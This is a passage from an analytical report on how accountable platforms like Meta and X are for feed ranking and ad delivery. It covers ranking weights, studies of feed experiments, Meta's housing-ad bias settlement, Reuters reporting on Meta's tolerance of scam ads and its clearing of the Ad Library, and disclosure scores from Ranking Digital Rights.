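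Regular updates make it possible to follow changes in policy. One user, Peter Mick, has kept an unofficial log of them, which nobody appears to have verified. According to his log, "not interested" became slightly weaker relative to a like between August and December 2026, falling from about 86 times its weight to 79. The weight for "not interested" moved from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, and only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts. Mick also found that X had created a label for posts that push people to reply, which would stop predicted replies from counting toward those posts' scores. The public code did not include the switch that turns the label on, so he could not tell whether X was using it.

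### Demotion of borderline content

Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that, wherever Facebook drew the line for prohibited content, posts tended to get more engagement as they approached it, even when people said afterward that they disliked them. Facebook responded by ranking such "borderline" posts lower. In the earlier example, if a model marked the immigration argument as borderline and the company halved its score from 0.455 to about 0.228, the wedding photo would come first again.

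Platforms use machine learning classifiers to find posts that they judge misleading, risky or offensive enough to restrict, but that do not break their rules badly enough to remove. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie calls restricting these posts "reduction". He argues in *Do Not Recommend?* (2022) that reduction is a form of content moderation and that public debate has wrongly concentrated on removal.

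Gillespie, in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, also objects to the word "borderline". The word suggests that posts fall in a natural order from acceptable to unacceptable, with a line between them, when the platform created both the order and the line. This matters for accountability because a user whose photograph is removed under a nudity rule can argue that it does not show what the rule prohibits, but it is much harder to argue that a post is not *near* a violation, especially if the user does not know that a classifier has marked it.

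One objection is that reduction cannot be held to the same standard as removal. Every feed puts some posts below others, so a platform could not give reasons for each low position, and no author is entitled to an audience. This is a fair point about ordinary ranking, but it applies less well to demotion, where the company has separately judged a post undesirable and could record that judgment and tell the author. Meta's concern about bad actors is plausible for the signals a classifier uses, but telling an author that the company demoted a post as suspected spam would reveal much less.

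X's code shows how different the standards for removal and reduction can be. When the viewer does not follow the author, X applies a stricter set of visibility checks, with 26 more than it applies for followers. For recommended posts, it uses spam classifiers that catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch more innocent posts. JOPR defends this trade-off as reasonable because nobody asked to see a post from a stranger. But an error can keep a post from most of the new readers its author is trying to reach, while followers see it as usual and notice nothing wrong.

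In August 2026, X began testing a partial remedy, a page called Under the Hood that shows selected users any labels that may have limited the visibility of their accounts or recent posts. X said it wanted people to be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to Social Media Today. X chooses the users at random from those whose accounts are at least a year old and have at least 10 posts in the past month. Users of the page learn more than authors usually do, but news reports on the launch do not mention a way to appeal against a label.

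### Experiments on the effects of ranking

Researchers have studied how these choices affect users by changing people's feeds and comparing the results. Academics ran the largest of these studies with Meta during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first instead of the default ranking.

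Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. Andy Guess discussed these results in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". The increase in untrustworthy content is evidence against treating a chronological feed as a safe baseline, since Meta's ranking had been filtering some of that content out.

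A smaller audit of Twitter found more reason for concern. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked about 800 users in February 2023 to rate posts that Twitter had selected for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones.

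Milli and colleagues then ranked the posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile content but may have given people more posts they already agreed with. Their audit shows that what engages users can differ from what satisfies them. It measured reactions to individual posts, so it does not establish that weeks of exposure make people more hostile.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested exposure over a longer period by reordering the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users for 10 days. The researchers used a large language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, then showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. Participants who saw more felt colder toward the opposing party, and those who saw fewer felt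 warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more also reported more sadness and anger immediately afterward. The change in feelings toward the opposing party was small, but the intervention was brief and affected only one kind of post.

The most recent large experiment found a different kind of political effect. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Moving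 users the other way had no comparable effect.

This asymmetry may explain much of the conflict with the Meta study. The algorithm on X showed people more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, as Nature Asia summarized, and it led some of them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm stop using it. Their null result therefore neither shows nor rules out that the algorithm had influenced those people earlier. The two studies also covered different platforms, years and ranking systems.

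The experimental results on hostility between parties still conflict. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect in either direction, while Piccardi and colleagues found one. This is possibly because switching the whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In the Meta study, for instance, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the ranking of hostile posts, so their result is better evidence that a particular ranking choice can affect hostility than that any platform's complete algorithm has increased it.

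The researchers also measure different kinds of harm. Most people would consider it harmful to make users sadder and angrier, but whether a shift toward conservative priorities is harmful depends on one's politics. Either way, if a feed can move political opinion by several percentage points, people of any party have an interest in knowing how the company ranks posts. The results on X also suggest that letting users switch to a chronological feed may not undo influence that has already occurred.

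### Ranking on the six elements

The table scores ranking on the large platforms in early 2023, before European legal duties on recommender systems applied.

| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Partial | Meta listed its main grounds for demotion, but no comparable rule governed the weights |
| Stated reasons | Absent | Platforms generally did not tell authors that they had demoted a post, or why |
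| Appeal | Absent | Users could not ask for a new decision on a post's ranking |
| Outside review | Absent | The Oversight Board could not hear user appeals about ranking, and researchers had no power to change it |
| Enforcement data | Absent | Meta's reports covered action against posts that broke its rules, which excludes most demotions of borderline posts |
| Legal duty | Absent | No general duty yet required platforms to explain or justify ranking |

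Twitter's 2023 release does not change these scores, because it did not commit the company to keeping the weights or to following any principle when changing them. X's label tool would earn partial credit for stating reasons, but only for the users X selects for its pilot.

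## How ad targeting and delivery work and who could check them

Meta's software predicts how people will respond to an ad much as it predicts how they will respond to a friend's post. The company decides how much each predicted action is worth in the feed, but for an ad, the advertiser's bid sets much of that value. The advertiser can also limit who is eligible to see the ad.

### The auction

Advertisers control the targeting. On Facebook they can choose people by location or interests, upload a list of customers, or ask Facebook to find users who resemble the people on it. Outsiders could test these options by buying ads. As Ali and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica did this in 2016 and placed housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook later settled several lawsuits and stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age,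 gender or ZIP code. According to Meta's developer instructions, *Ads and Commerce*, the company widened the credit category in January 2025 to cover financial products and services in general. Meta may reject an ad if the advertiser does not declare the right category.

Delivery begins once the ad is running. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides each auction:

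total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

For an ad that aims for clicks, the estimated action rate is the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a warehouse company targets a job ad at every adult in a city and bids $2.00 per click. A furniture shop bids $3.00 per click for the same audience, and both ads have a quality score of 0.005.

| Viewer | Warehouse job ad | Furniture ad | Winner |
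|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 2.00 × 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.045 | 3.00 × 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.035 | Job ad |
| A woman | 2.00 × 0.012 + 0.005 = 0.029 | 3.00 × 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.035 | Furniture ad |

The job ad wins the man's slot despite its lower bid because its predicted click rate is twice as high. The furniture shop would have won that slot if its ad's quality score had been 0.011 higher.

If the predictions differed only by gender, the job ad would reach only men, even though the company targeted everyone. In real auctions, many ads compete and their scores vary, so the audience would skew male but include some women. But because the ad with the highest score gets the whole slot, a modest difference in predictions can produce a large difference in who sees the ad.

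The example also shows why some viewers cost more than others. The warehouse company must bid more than $1.50 to win the man's slot and more than $2.50 to win the woman's. Facebook told advertisers that ads with higher relevance scores would cost less to deliver. Advertisers cannot do this calculation for their own ads because they generally set a budget and let Meta bid for each viewer. Meta does not report those bids or what each viewer cost.

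### How Ali and colleagues measured delivery

To find out whether delivery skewed audiences, Ali and colleagues had to separate its effect from the effects of targeting and competition between advertisers. They bought hundreds of ads for a little over $8,500. Within each experiment they ran the ads at the same time with the same targeting, and usually changed only the budget or the content. For many tests they uploaded lists of a million random North American phone numbers. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. The lists gave them comparable audiences that did not overlap.

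Facebook reported the gender of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then estimate the racial makeup of the people who saw an ad from Facebook's report of where it was shown. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the areas swapped to check whether local demand explained the result. The estimates were imperfect because about 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen areas.

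Budget alone changed the share of men who saw an ad. Audiences were more than 55% male for ads with very low daily budgets and less than 45% male for ads with high ones. This would happen if women cost more to reach, as in the example above.

Content made a much larger difference. Every ad in the table below had targeting that was neutral with respect to gender and race.

| Ad | Audience it reached |
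|---|---|
| Bodybuilding | More than 75% men |
| Cosmetics | More than 90% women |
| Best country albums | 80% white |
| Best hip-hop albums | 13% white |
| Lumber jobs | More than 90% men, more than 70% white |
| Janitor jobs | More than 65% women, more than 75% Black |

Each job ad ran with five different images, four showing people of different races and genders and one showing nobody. The audiences for housing ads skewed little by gender but clearly by race. The share of Black users ranged from about 51% for cheap houses to more than 72% for luxury rentals.

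In another test, the researchers swapped the images in the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. Like the test with nearly invisible images, this suggests that Facebook's software had classified the images and was not simply responding to viewers.

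When the researchers targeted the phone-number audiences with the invisible images, the stereotypically male and female images differed by about 4 percentage points in the share of men they reached. When they targeted all adult US users, the difference grew to about 15 points. Restrictions on targeting can therefore make delivery more important, because they push advertisers toward larger audiences, which give the platform more people to choose from.

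Ali and colleagues measured only their own ads, so they cannot say who sees ads for lumber jobs on Facebook in general. They also do not claim that every skew is wrong. A job ad that mostly reaches men might break the law, but a cosmetics ad that mostly reaches women is unlikely to.

The people affected could not have discovered this themselves. An employer could see that its ad had reached mostly men, but not that it had reached mostly white people. A woman who never received the lumber ad had no reason to know it existed, whereas she could have found the same ad in a newspaper by buying a copy.

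### The US housing case

In June 2022 the Justice Department brought its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, suing Meta and announcing a settlement on the same day. The department objected to Meta's targeting options, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's chosen group, and the delivery algorithms. It alleged that Meta had deliberately classified users by protected characteristics such as race and sex, and that its algorithms had unequal effects on different groups.

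The civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the Act and a negligible sum for Meta. The other terms were more demanding, requiring Meta to stop using the similarity tool for housing ads and build a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of those ads, subject to the department's approval and court oversight. Facebook had at first disputed the claim about its delivery system, but Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reached different demographic groups even when advertisers did not target by gender, age or ZIP code.

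#### How the variance reduction system works

Meta's variance reduction system compares two shares for each group. One is the group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days, and the other is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The system then calculates:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of an ad's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Removing the disparity would mean moving one-tenth of the showings from women to men. The software raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers to reduce the disparity. Meta uses the gender that users state, but estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

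The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep variance to 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of covered housing ads, and by estimated race for 81.0%. Meta's technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reported significant improvements in simulations and in tests on Meta's platform.

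#### Whether it worked

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that ad. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and the test needed one ad in each pair to go undeclared. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. Most of the gender results were already below 5% without it.

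The race result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers estimated the eligible shares from ads the system had adjusted, which assumes that the system works. But the raw figures, which do not depend on that assumption, also changed substantially. An ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and about 43–44% Black with it.

The system also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. For the hair product ad, it made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people. In four of six tests, fewer people in both of the groups being compared saw it.

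Results were worse where Meta had no legal target to meet. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it would extend the system to US employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad to be a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta applied a weaker version of the system where it was acting voluntarily.

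Another weakness of the settlement is that it counts showings rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender. It also gives a large campaign no more weight than a small one. In a sample of political ads that Imana and colleagues used for comparison, the largest 19% of ads accounted for 79% of all showings. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings unadjusted, although the researchers do not claim that it has.

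An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks compliance. Meta pays Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and every four months sends it aggregated figures, which Guidehouse uses to recalculate the variance. Guidehouse runs no test ads and has no privileged access to Meta's internal data, so it can find an arithmetical error much more easily than an inaccurate count. It also receives no information on costs, where Imana and colleagues found the main drawback.

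Other designs might avoid that drawback. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an ad's budget between demographic groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see and relying less on the platform's judgment of relevance.

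### Scam advertising and the revenue limit

The housing case was about who sees a legitimate ad. Meta also publishes rules on which ads may run, and they prohibit scams. Starting in November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents it had obtained about how Meta enforced those rules. The stories are reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads that showed clear signs of fraud. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen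 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but it also lets many dishonest ones keep advertising. If the estimates were accurate, nine in ten advertisers given a 90% chance of fraud would be fraudulent, but Meta would not ban any of them.

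Meta made likely scammers below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". This reduced the number of scam ads it sold but increased its income from each one. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties were not simply a way to profit from fraud.

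According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue from legitimate ads blocked by mistake. Fortune (2025) described the figure as the most that Meta was willing to forgo, while Stone said it came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That goal is hard to reconcile with a company-wide ceiling of 0.15%, so the limit may have applied only to this team's measures.

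Even when it applies to only one team, a revenue limit changes what the published rule means in practice. If prohibited ads bring in 1% of revenue, a limit of 0.15% allows the team to remove at most 15% of them by value. If they bring in 10%, the team can remove at most 1.5%. Enforcement therefore weakens as prohibited ads bring in a larger share of revenue, and nobody can tell this from reading the published rule.

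The published text also did not show how much more leniently Meta treated advertisers that spent more. According to the documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some high-spending accounts could accumulate more than 500 strikes. When Meta's software flagged ads from its main Chinese agencies, the ads stayed up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days. Cross-check gave prominent users' posts much the same protection. When a staff member asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish agencies whose accounts had run many prohibited ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

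Meta could enforce its rules more strictly when it chose to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut prohibited ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

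Some of the failures came from the rules, not their enforcement. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found only 23% broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of fake concert tickets and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

Reuters also reported that Meta had decided not to verify every advertiser's identity unless the law required it. Staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Taiwan made verification compulsory and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads then fell by 96%. That figure covers only one kind of scam, and Taiwan had also introduced other measures, including its own software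 to scan ads. In Meta's own tests in markets with compulsory verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. But Meta showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which moved some of the harm there.

All this evidence comes from documents Reuters selected, and Stone said they gave a distorted picture. Without the leak, however, outsiders would have known that Meta prohibited scams but not how certain it had to be before banning an advertiser.

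### Ad archives

Ad archives give the public one way to inspect platforms' advertising. Meta opened its Ad Library, a searchable database of the ads on its platforms, in 2018, and Google and other companies soon opened their own. The companies created these archives voluntarily, but European law now requires large platforms to keep them.

An archive lets outsiders see ads that were aimed at other people and gives researchers data. Imana and colleagues, for example, used the Ad Library to collect the budgets and reach of almost 33,000 political ads. But a job ad's entry in an archive does not show which eligible people never saw the ad. Ali and colleagues concluded in 2019 that Facebook's transparency measures were not enough to study the effects of delivery. Rochefort (2025), in *Online advertising, content moderation, and corporate accountability*, argues that platforms still disclose less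 about advertising than outside oversight requires, and cites several studies of ad archives, including a 2024 stress test by Mozilla and CheckFirst.

A company can also change what an archive's users find. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library for scams as a simple test of Meta's enforcement. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, they found no scam ads for four days in a row. Meta added the method to a playbook for other countries.

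Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Those removals protected some users. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all advertising in Japan, and once Meta had focused its removals on those searches, the results no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the platform.

Outsiders can avoid this problem by buying ads, as Ali and colleagues did. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed ads that asked people if they wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. Meta's rules on get-rich-quick schemes should have stopped the ads, but they ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. His test shows that prohibited ads could get through, but it included too few ads to measure how often this happens.

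### Brand safety

Advertisers influence the rules for ordinary posts too. Companies do not want their ads to appear beside violent or hateful material, a concern known as brand safety. Rochefort draws on a 2023 study by Griffin, *From Brand Safety to Suitability*, to argue that platforms moderate content partly to satisfy advertisers. On this view, a rule against graphic violence protects users and also makes ad space easier to sell.

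In 2020, more than 1,200 businesses and non-profits stopped advertising on Facebook in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit. Reddit, which relies on volunteer moderators, told investors before going public that moderation failures could damage its advertising business. According to a 2022 document that Reuters reviewed, Meta staff were to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers.

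This evidence shows that platforms had a commercial reason to moderate content, but not how much advertisers influenced any particular rule. The 2020 boycott cannot explain why Facebook wrote detailed content rules, because the company had published them two years earlier. Advertisers may have complained privately before then, but users cannot tell from the Community Standards whether they did.

### Advertising on the six elements

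The scores below are for Meta and exclude duties under European law. US housing ads have their own column because the settlement made Meta more formally accountable for how it delivered them than for how it delivered other ads.

| Element | Rules on ad content | Delivery of most ads | Delivery of US housing ads, 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Present | Absent | Present |
| Stated reasons | Partial at most | Absent | Absent |
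| Appeal | Partial at most | Absent | Absent |
| Outside review | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Enforcement data | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Legal duty | Partial | Partial | Present |

The scores for reasons and appeals on ad content are the least certain. New America's *The Algorithms Behind Digital Advertising* (2020) recommended that platforms give meaningful notice and a robust appeals process to advertisers whose ads they remove, and to users who report ads. Enforcement data on ad content are partial because Meta reports how many scam ads it removes, but not a current estimate of what it earns from those it misses.

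Ad delivery in general gets partial credit for a legal duty because US law prohibits discrimination in marketing jobs and credit as well as housing. The scores in the last column depend on a court-supervised settlement that was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Fair Housing Act has no end date, but the numerical targets and the outside reviewer came from the settlement.

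## How large the accountability gap was and why it formed

The scores in the earlier sections describe Meta more than any other company, and they depend on judgments about what deserves partial credit. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that has compared technology companies since 2015, provides a separate measure. It also found a gap, but a narrower one, partly because most companies disclosed less about their content rules than Meta did.

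### How the index scores companies

The 2020 index had 58 indicators, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology*. Each indicator consisted of several questions, called elements. Researchers gave a company full, partial or no credit for each element, then averaged the results.

One draft indicator on ad targeting, for example, had six elements, including whether the company disclosed which targeting options it prohibited and whether it disclosed that people reviewed software-generated audience categories before advertisers could use them. If partial credit counts as half, a company with full credit for one element, partial credit for another and none for the other four would score 25%.

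Researchers ask many of the same questions about content rules, advertising and ranking. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index Methodology* (2020) has parallel indicators for access to a company's terms of service, ad content rules, ad targeting rules and algorithm policies. But it has an indicator for appeals against content moderation and none for appeals against ranking, so its scores provide little information about that part of the accountability gap.

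The index measures what companies disclose, not what they do. Companies can comment on their preliminary results, but researchers change a score only if the company points to a public document. A company with good practices therefore scores badly if it doesn't publish them, and a company can score well by publishing rules it ignores.

A company can understand its ranking system well and still tell the public almost nothing about it. The leaked Facebook documents show staff testing ranking changes and measuring the effects. Biddle and Zhang overlook this possibility in *Moving fast and breaking us all*, an essay published with the 2020 index, when they treat the lack of public explanation as a sign that companies do not oversee their own systems.

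### What companies disclosed in 2020

Brouillette, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *RDR Corporate Accountability Index*, tested 25 draft indicators on eight companies before adding questions about algorithms and advertising to the index. The companies were five US platforms (Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter) and three European telecommunications companies. The researchers assigned no scores in this pilot, but they found that none of the eight had published a clear policy on how it developed and trained its algorithms.

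Most of the companies published rules on ad content that were easy to find. All four US platforms tested on ad targeting disclosed at least some limits on it. Twitter, for instance, prohibited targeting based on race, religion, politics, sex life or health. But none of the companies published data on the ads they removed or the advertisers they suspended for breaking either set of rules, so outsiders could not tell how often the companies enforced them.

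Ranking Digital Rights' full 2020 index, published in early 2021, covered 26 companies. Its *Key findings* reports that seven of them published some data on how they enforced their own content rules, up from none in 2015. Companies "disclosed almost nothing" about how they used algorithms, and even less about how they developed and trained them.

The new questions lowered companies' total scores by five points on average, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021). Google lost more than 13 points and Facebook more than 11. Both had scored relatively well on the older questions, and their lower scores on the new ones pulled their averages down, so the declines don't necessarily mean that either company had become more secretive. Twitter disclosed more about its advertising rules and lost only about two points.

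### Scores in 2025

Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) groups related indicators by theme, which allows a more direct comparison. The figures below for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, come from Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary of the same data.

| Company | Policy enforcement | Targeted advertising | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 62% | 49% | 38% |
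| X | 43% | 47% | 21% |
| Meta | 40% | 29% | 27% |
| Yandex | 37% | 33% | 19% |
| Amazon | 18% | 26% | 8% |
| Apple | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| Average of all 14 companies | 34% | 32% | 21% |

On average, companies scored 13 points lower on algorithms than on policy enforcement, but only two points lower on advertising. X, Amazon and Apple scored higher on advertising than on policy enforcement. By this measure, most of the gap concerned algorithms.

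The themes overlap, because six of the 12 components of the policy enforcement score concern advertising or algorithms, not users' posts. If those six scored lower than the other six, the table understates the gap between content rules and algorithms. For example, if they averaged 21%, the same as algorithmic transparency, the other six would have to average 47% to produce the overall 34%, and the gap would be 26 points instead of 13. They may have averaged more than 21%, since companies publish their ad content rules fairly openly.

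The advertising score includes several indicators on how companies collect and share personal data, so a company can raise its score by explaining its privacy practices without saying anything about ad delivery.

X scored no better than average on algorithms, although Twitter had released part of its ranking code in 2023. This is probably because many of the questions concern policies and human rights commitments, which published code does not provide.

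Companies made little progress between 2020 and 2025. Meta's overall score in Ranking Digital Rights' index rose from 45% in 2020 to 46% in 2022 and 47% in 2025. No company scored above 50% on targeted advertising in any of the three editions, according to the index's *Executive Summary* (2025). In 2025 Meta gave more detail about how it ranked posts on Facebook and Instagram, but its reporting on content rules stalled. Much of that reporting still used the category "content actioned", which does not distinguish removed posts from banned accounts or fact-checking labels.

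Companies could also stop disclosing information. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and its overall score fell 14.62 points between the 2022 and 2025 editions, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025). X's accountability for content rules had depended partly on voluntary reports that a new owner could stop.

### Removals are easier to notice

One explanation for the gap is that a removal gives a particular person something to complain about, whereas the harm from ranking is usually statistical. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts that would each have received 400 views. Their authors lose 400,000 views in total, and each can find out what happened. Now suppose a ranking change reduces the reach of a million such posts by 10%. Their authors lose 40 million views, 100 times as many, but each sees only that a post received 360 views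 instead of 400, which could easily be chance.

People can question a demotion when they can see it, as happened on Instagram in October 2020. Nigerians were protesting against a police unit known as SARS, and Instagram's software confused the hashtag #EndSARS with coronavirus misinformation, labeled some of the posts false and reduced their distribution. As Biddle and Zhang recount, the legal scholar Tomiwa Ilori asked about the error and a Facebook employee explained how it had happened. Without the label, the protesters would have had much less reason to suspect an error.

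Users can also discover ranking errors when the errors involve someone famous. In April 2020, users of the Russian search engine Yandex noticed that results about the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had become overwhelmingly negative. Yandex blamed an experimental feature, which it had since removed. A similar error affecting an unknown person would probably have gone unnoticed.

Facebook did not create a formal way to contest ranking even after BuzzFeed's chief executive complained directly to the company about the 2018 ranking change.

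### A process designed for single cases

Another explanation is that the American lawyers who shaped the early content moderation rules were used to a process in which someone applies a rule to a set of facts and a higher body reviews the result. This process works for a removed photograph, but it is much less useful for deciding how much a predicted reply should count in a ranking formula.

In her 2022 article *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek argues that scholars and lawmakers wrongly picture content moderation as a huge number of separate speech decisions that need better review afterward. At this scale, the more important choices come earlier, such as how a company designs its automated tools and which errors it prefers to make. An appeal can correct one error but will rarely reveal that a classifier makes the same error more often in one language than another.

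She proposes regulating the system as well as its individual results. For example, the law could require companies to separate the staff who enforce content rules from those responsible for growth or government relations, and to explain their moderation plans in advance. The breast cancer case supports her argument, since the Oversight Board's advice on automation affected far more posts than its binding ruling did.

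Douek's article explains why a court-like process would neglect ranking, but not why companies chose that process. They may have copied what their lawyers knew or preferred a form of review that left the design of their systems alone.

### Ranking and advertising earn the revenue

In their 2020 report *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, Maréchal and Biddle argue that the main problem is how platforms make money. A platform collects data about its users, predicts what will hold their attention, and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. A binding public rule on ranking or ad delivery could limit how the company makes money. A rule against nudity costs the company much less, and may even increase revenue by reassuring advertisers.

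New America's *Charting a Path Forward* calls algorithmic tailoring "an important revenue generator". Ranking Digital Rights says in its 2020 findings that companies have resisted regulation based on human rights because it often clashes with their business model.

The leaked documents are the best evidence for this view. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a ranking change if it materially reduced Facebook's main engagement metric, and a Meta employee cited the effect on revenue as a reason not to punish agencies that ran prohibited ads. The documents show that commercial goals influenced how Meta ran its systems, but they are weaker evidence of why it kept the ranking weights secret or offered no appeal.

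Advertising revenue alone does not predict how much a company will disclose. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing, yet both disclosed less about algorithms than ByteDance, X or Meta, which depend much more on advertising. The comparison does not refute the business-model explanation, because the social media companies have faced more public pressure.

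### Trade secrets and the law

Ranking formulas may also be trade secrets. A competitor gains little from reading Facebook's nudity rules but could learn something from its ranking weights. This is a reason to withhold the weights and the trained models, but not a good reason to refuse to tell authors that the company has demoted their posts or to let them contest the decision, since neither requires publishing the formula. X has also published many of its weights, which suggests that a platform can reveal them and stay in business.

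US law gave companies little reason to do more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post and for removing material in good faith. Courts have usually, but not always, applied this immunity to recommendations. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to tell private companies which speech to carry. Because these protections covered both removals and ranking, they help explain why US law didn't require appeals for either, but not why companies voluntarily offered them only for removals.

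Legal requirements elsewhere led to some disclosure. In 2022 China began requiring certain providers of recommendation algorithms to submit basic information about them to the government. Ndiwalana reports in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that Alibaba responded by telling users the core principles behind the major algorithms on its key platforms. Alibaba scored 36% on algorithmic transparency in 2025, second only to ByteDance. Tencent, another large Chinese company, scored 8%, so the regulation did not produce the same public disclosure at every company.

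Researchers at NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), found similar variation in access to platform data. NetLab's *Executive Summary* reports that differences in regulation mattered less than expected because implementation still depended heavily on the platforms. NetLab's *Results* concludes that transparency is a corporate choice, not the result of technical, commercial or legal constraints. This is probably too strong, because the same study ranks Meta among the best sources of advertising data specifically in regulated markets, which suggests that the law influenced Meta's choice.

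### Who decides what counts as compliance

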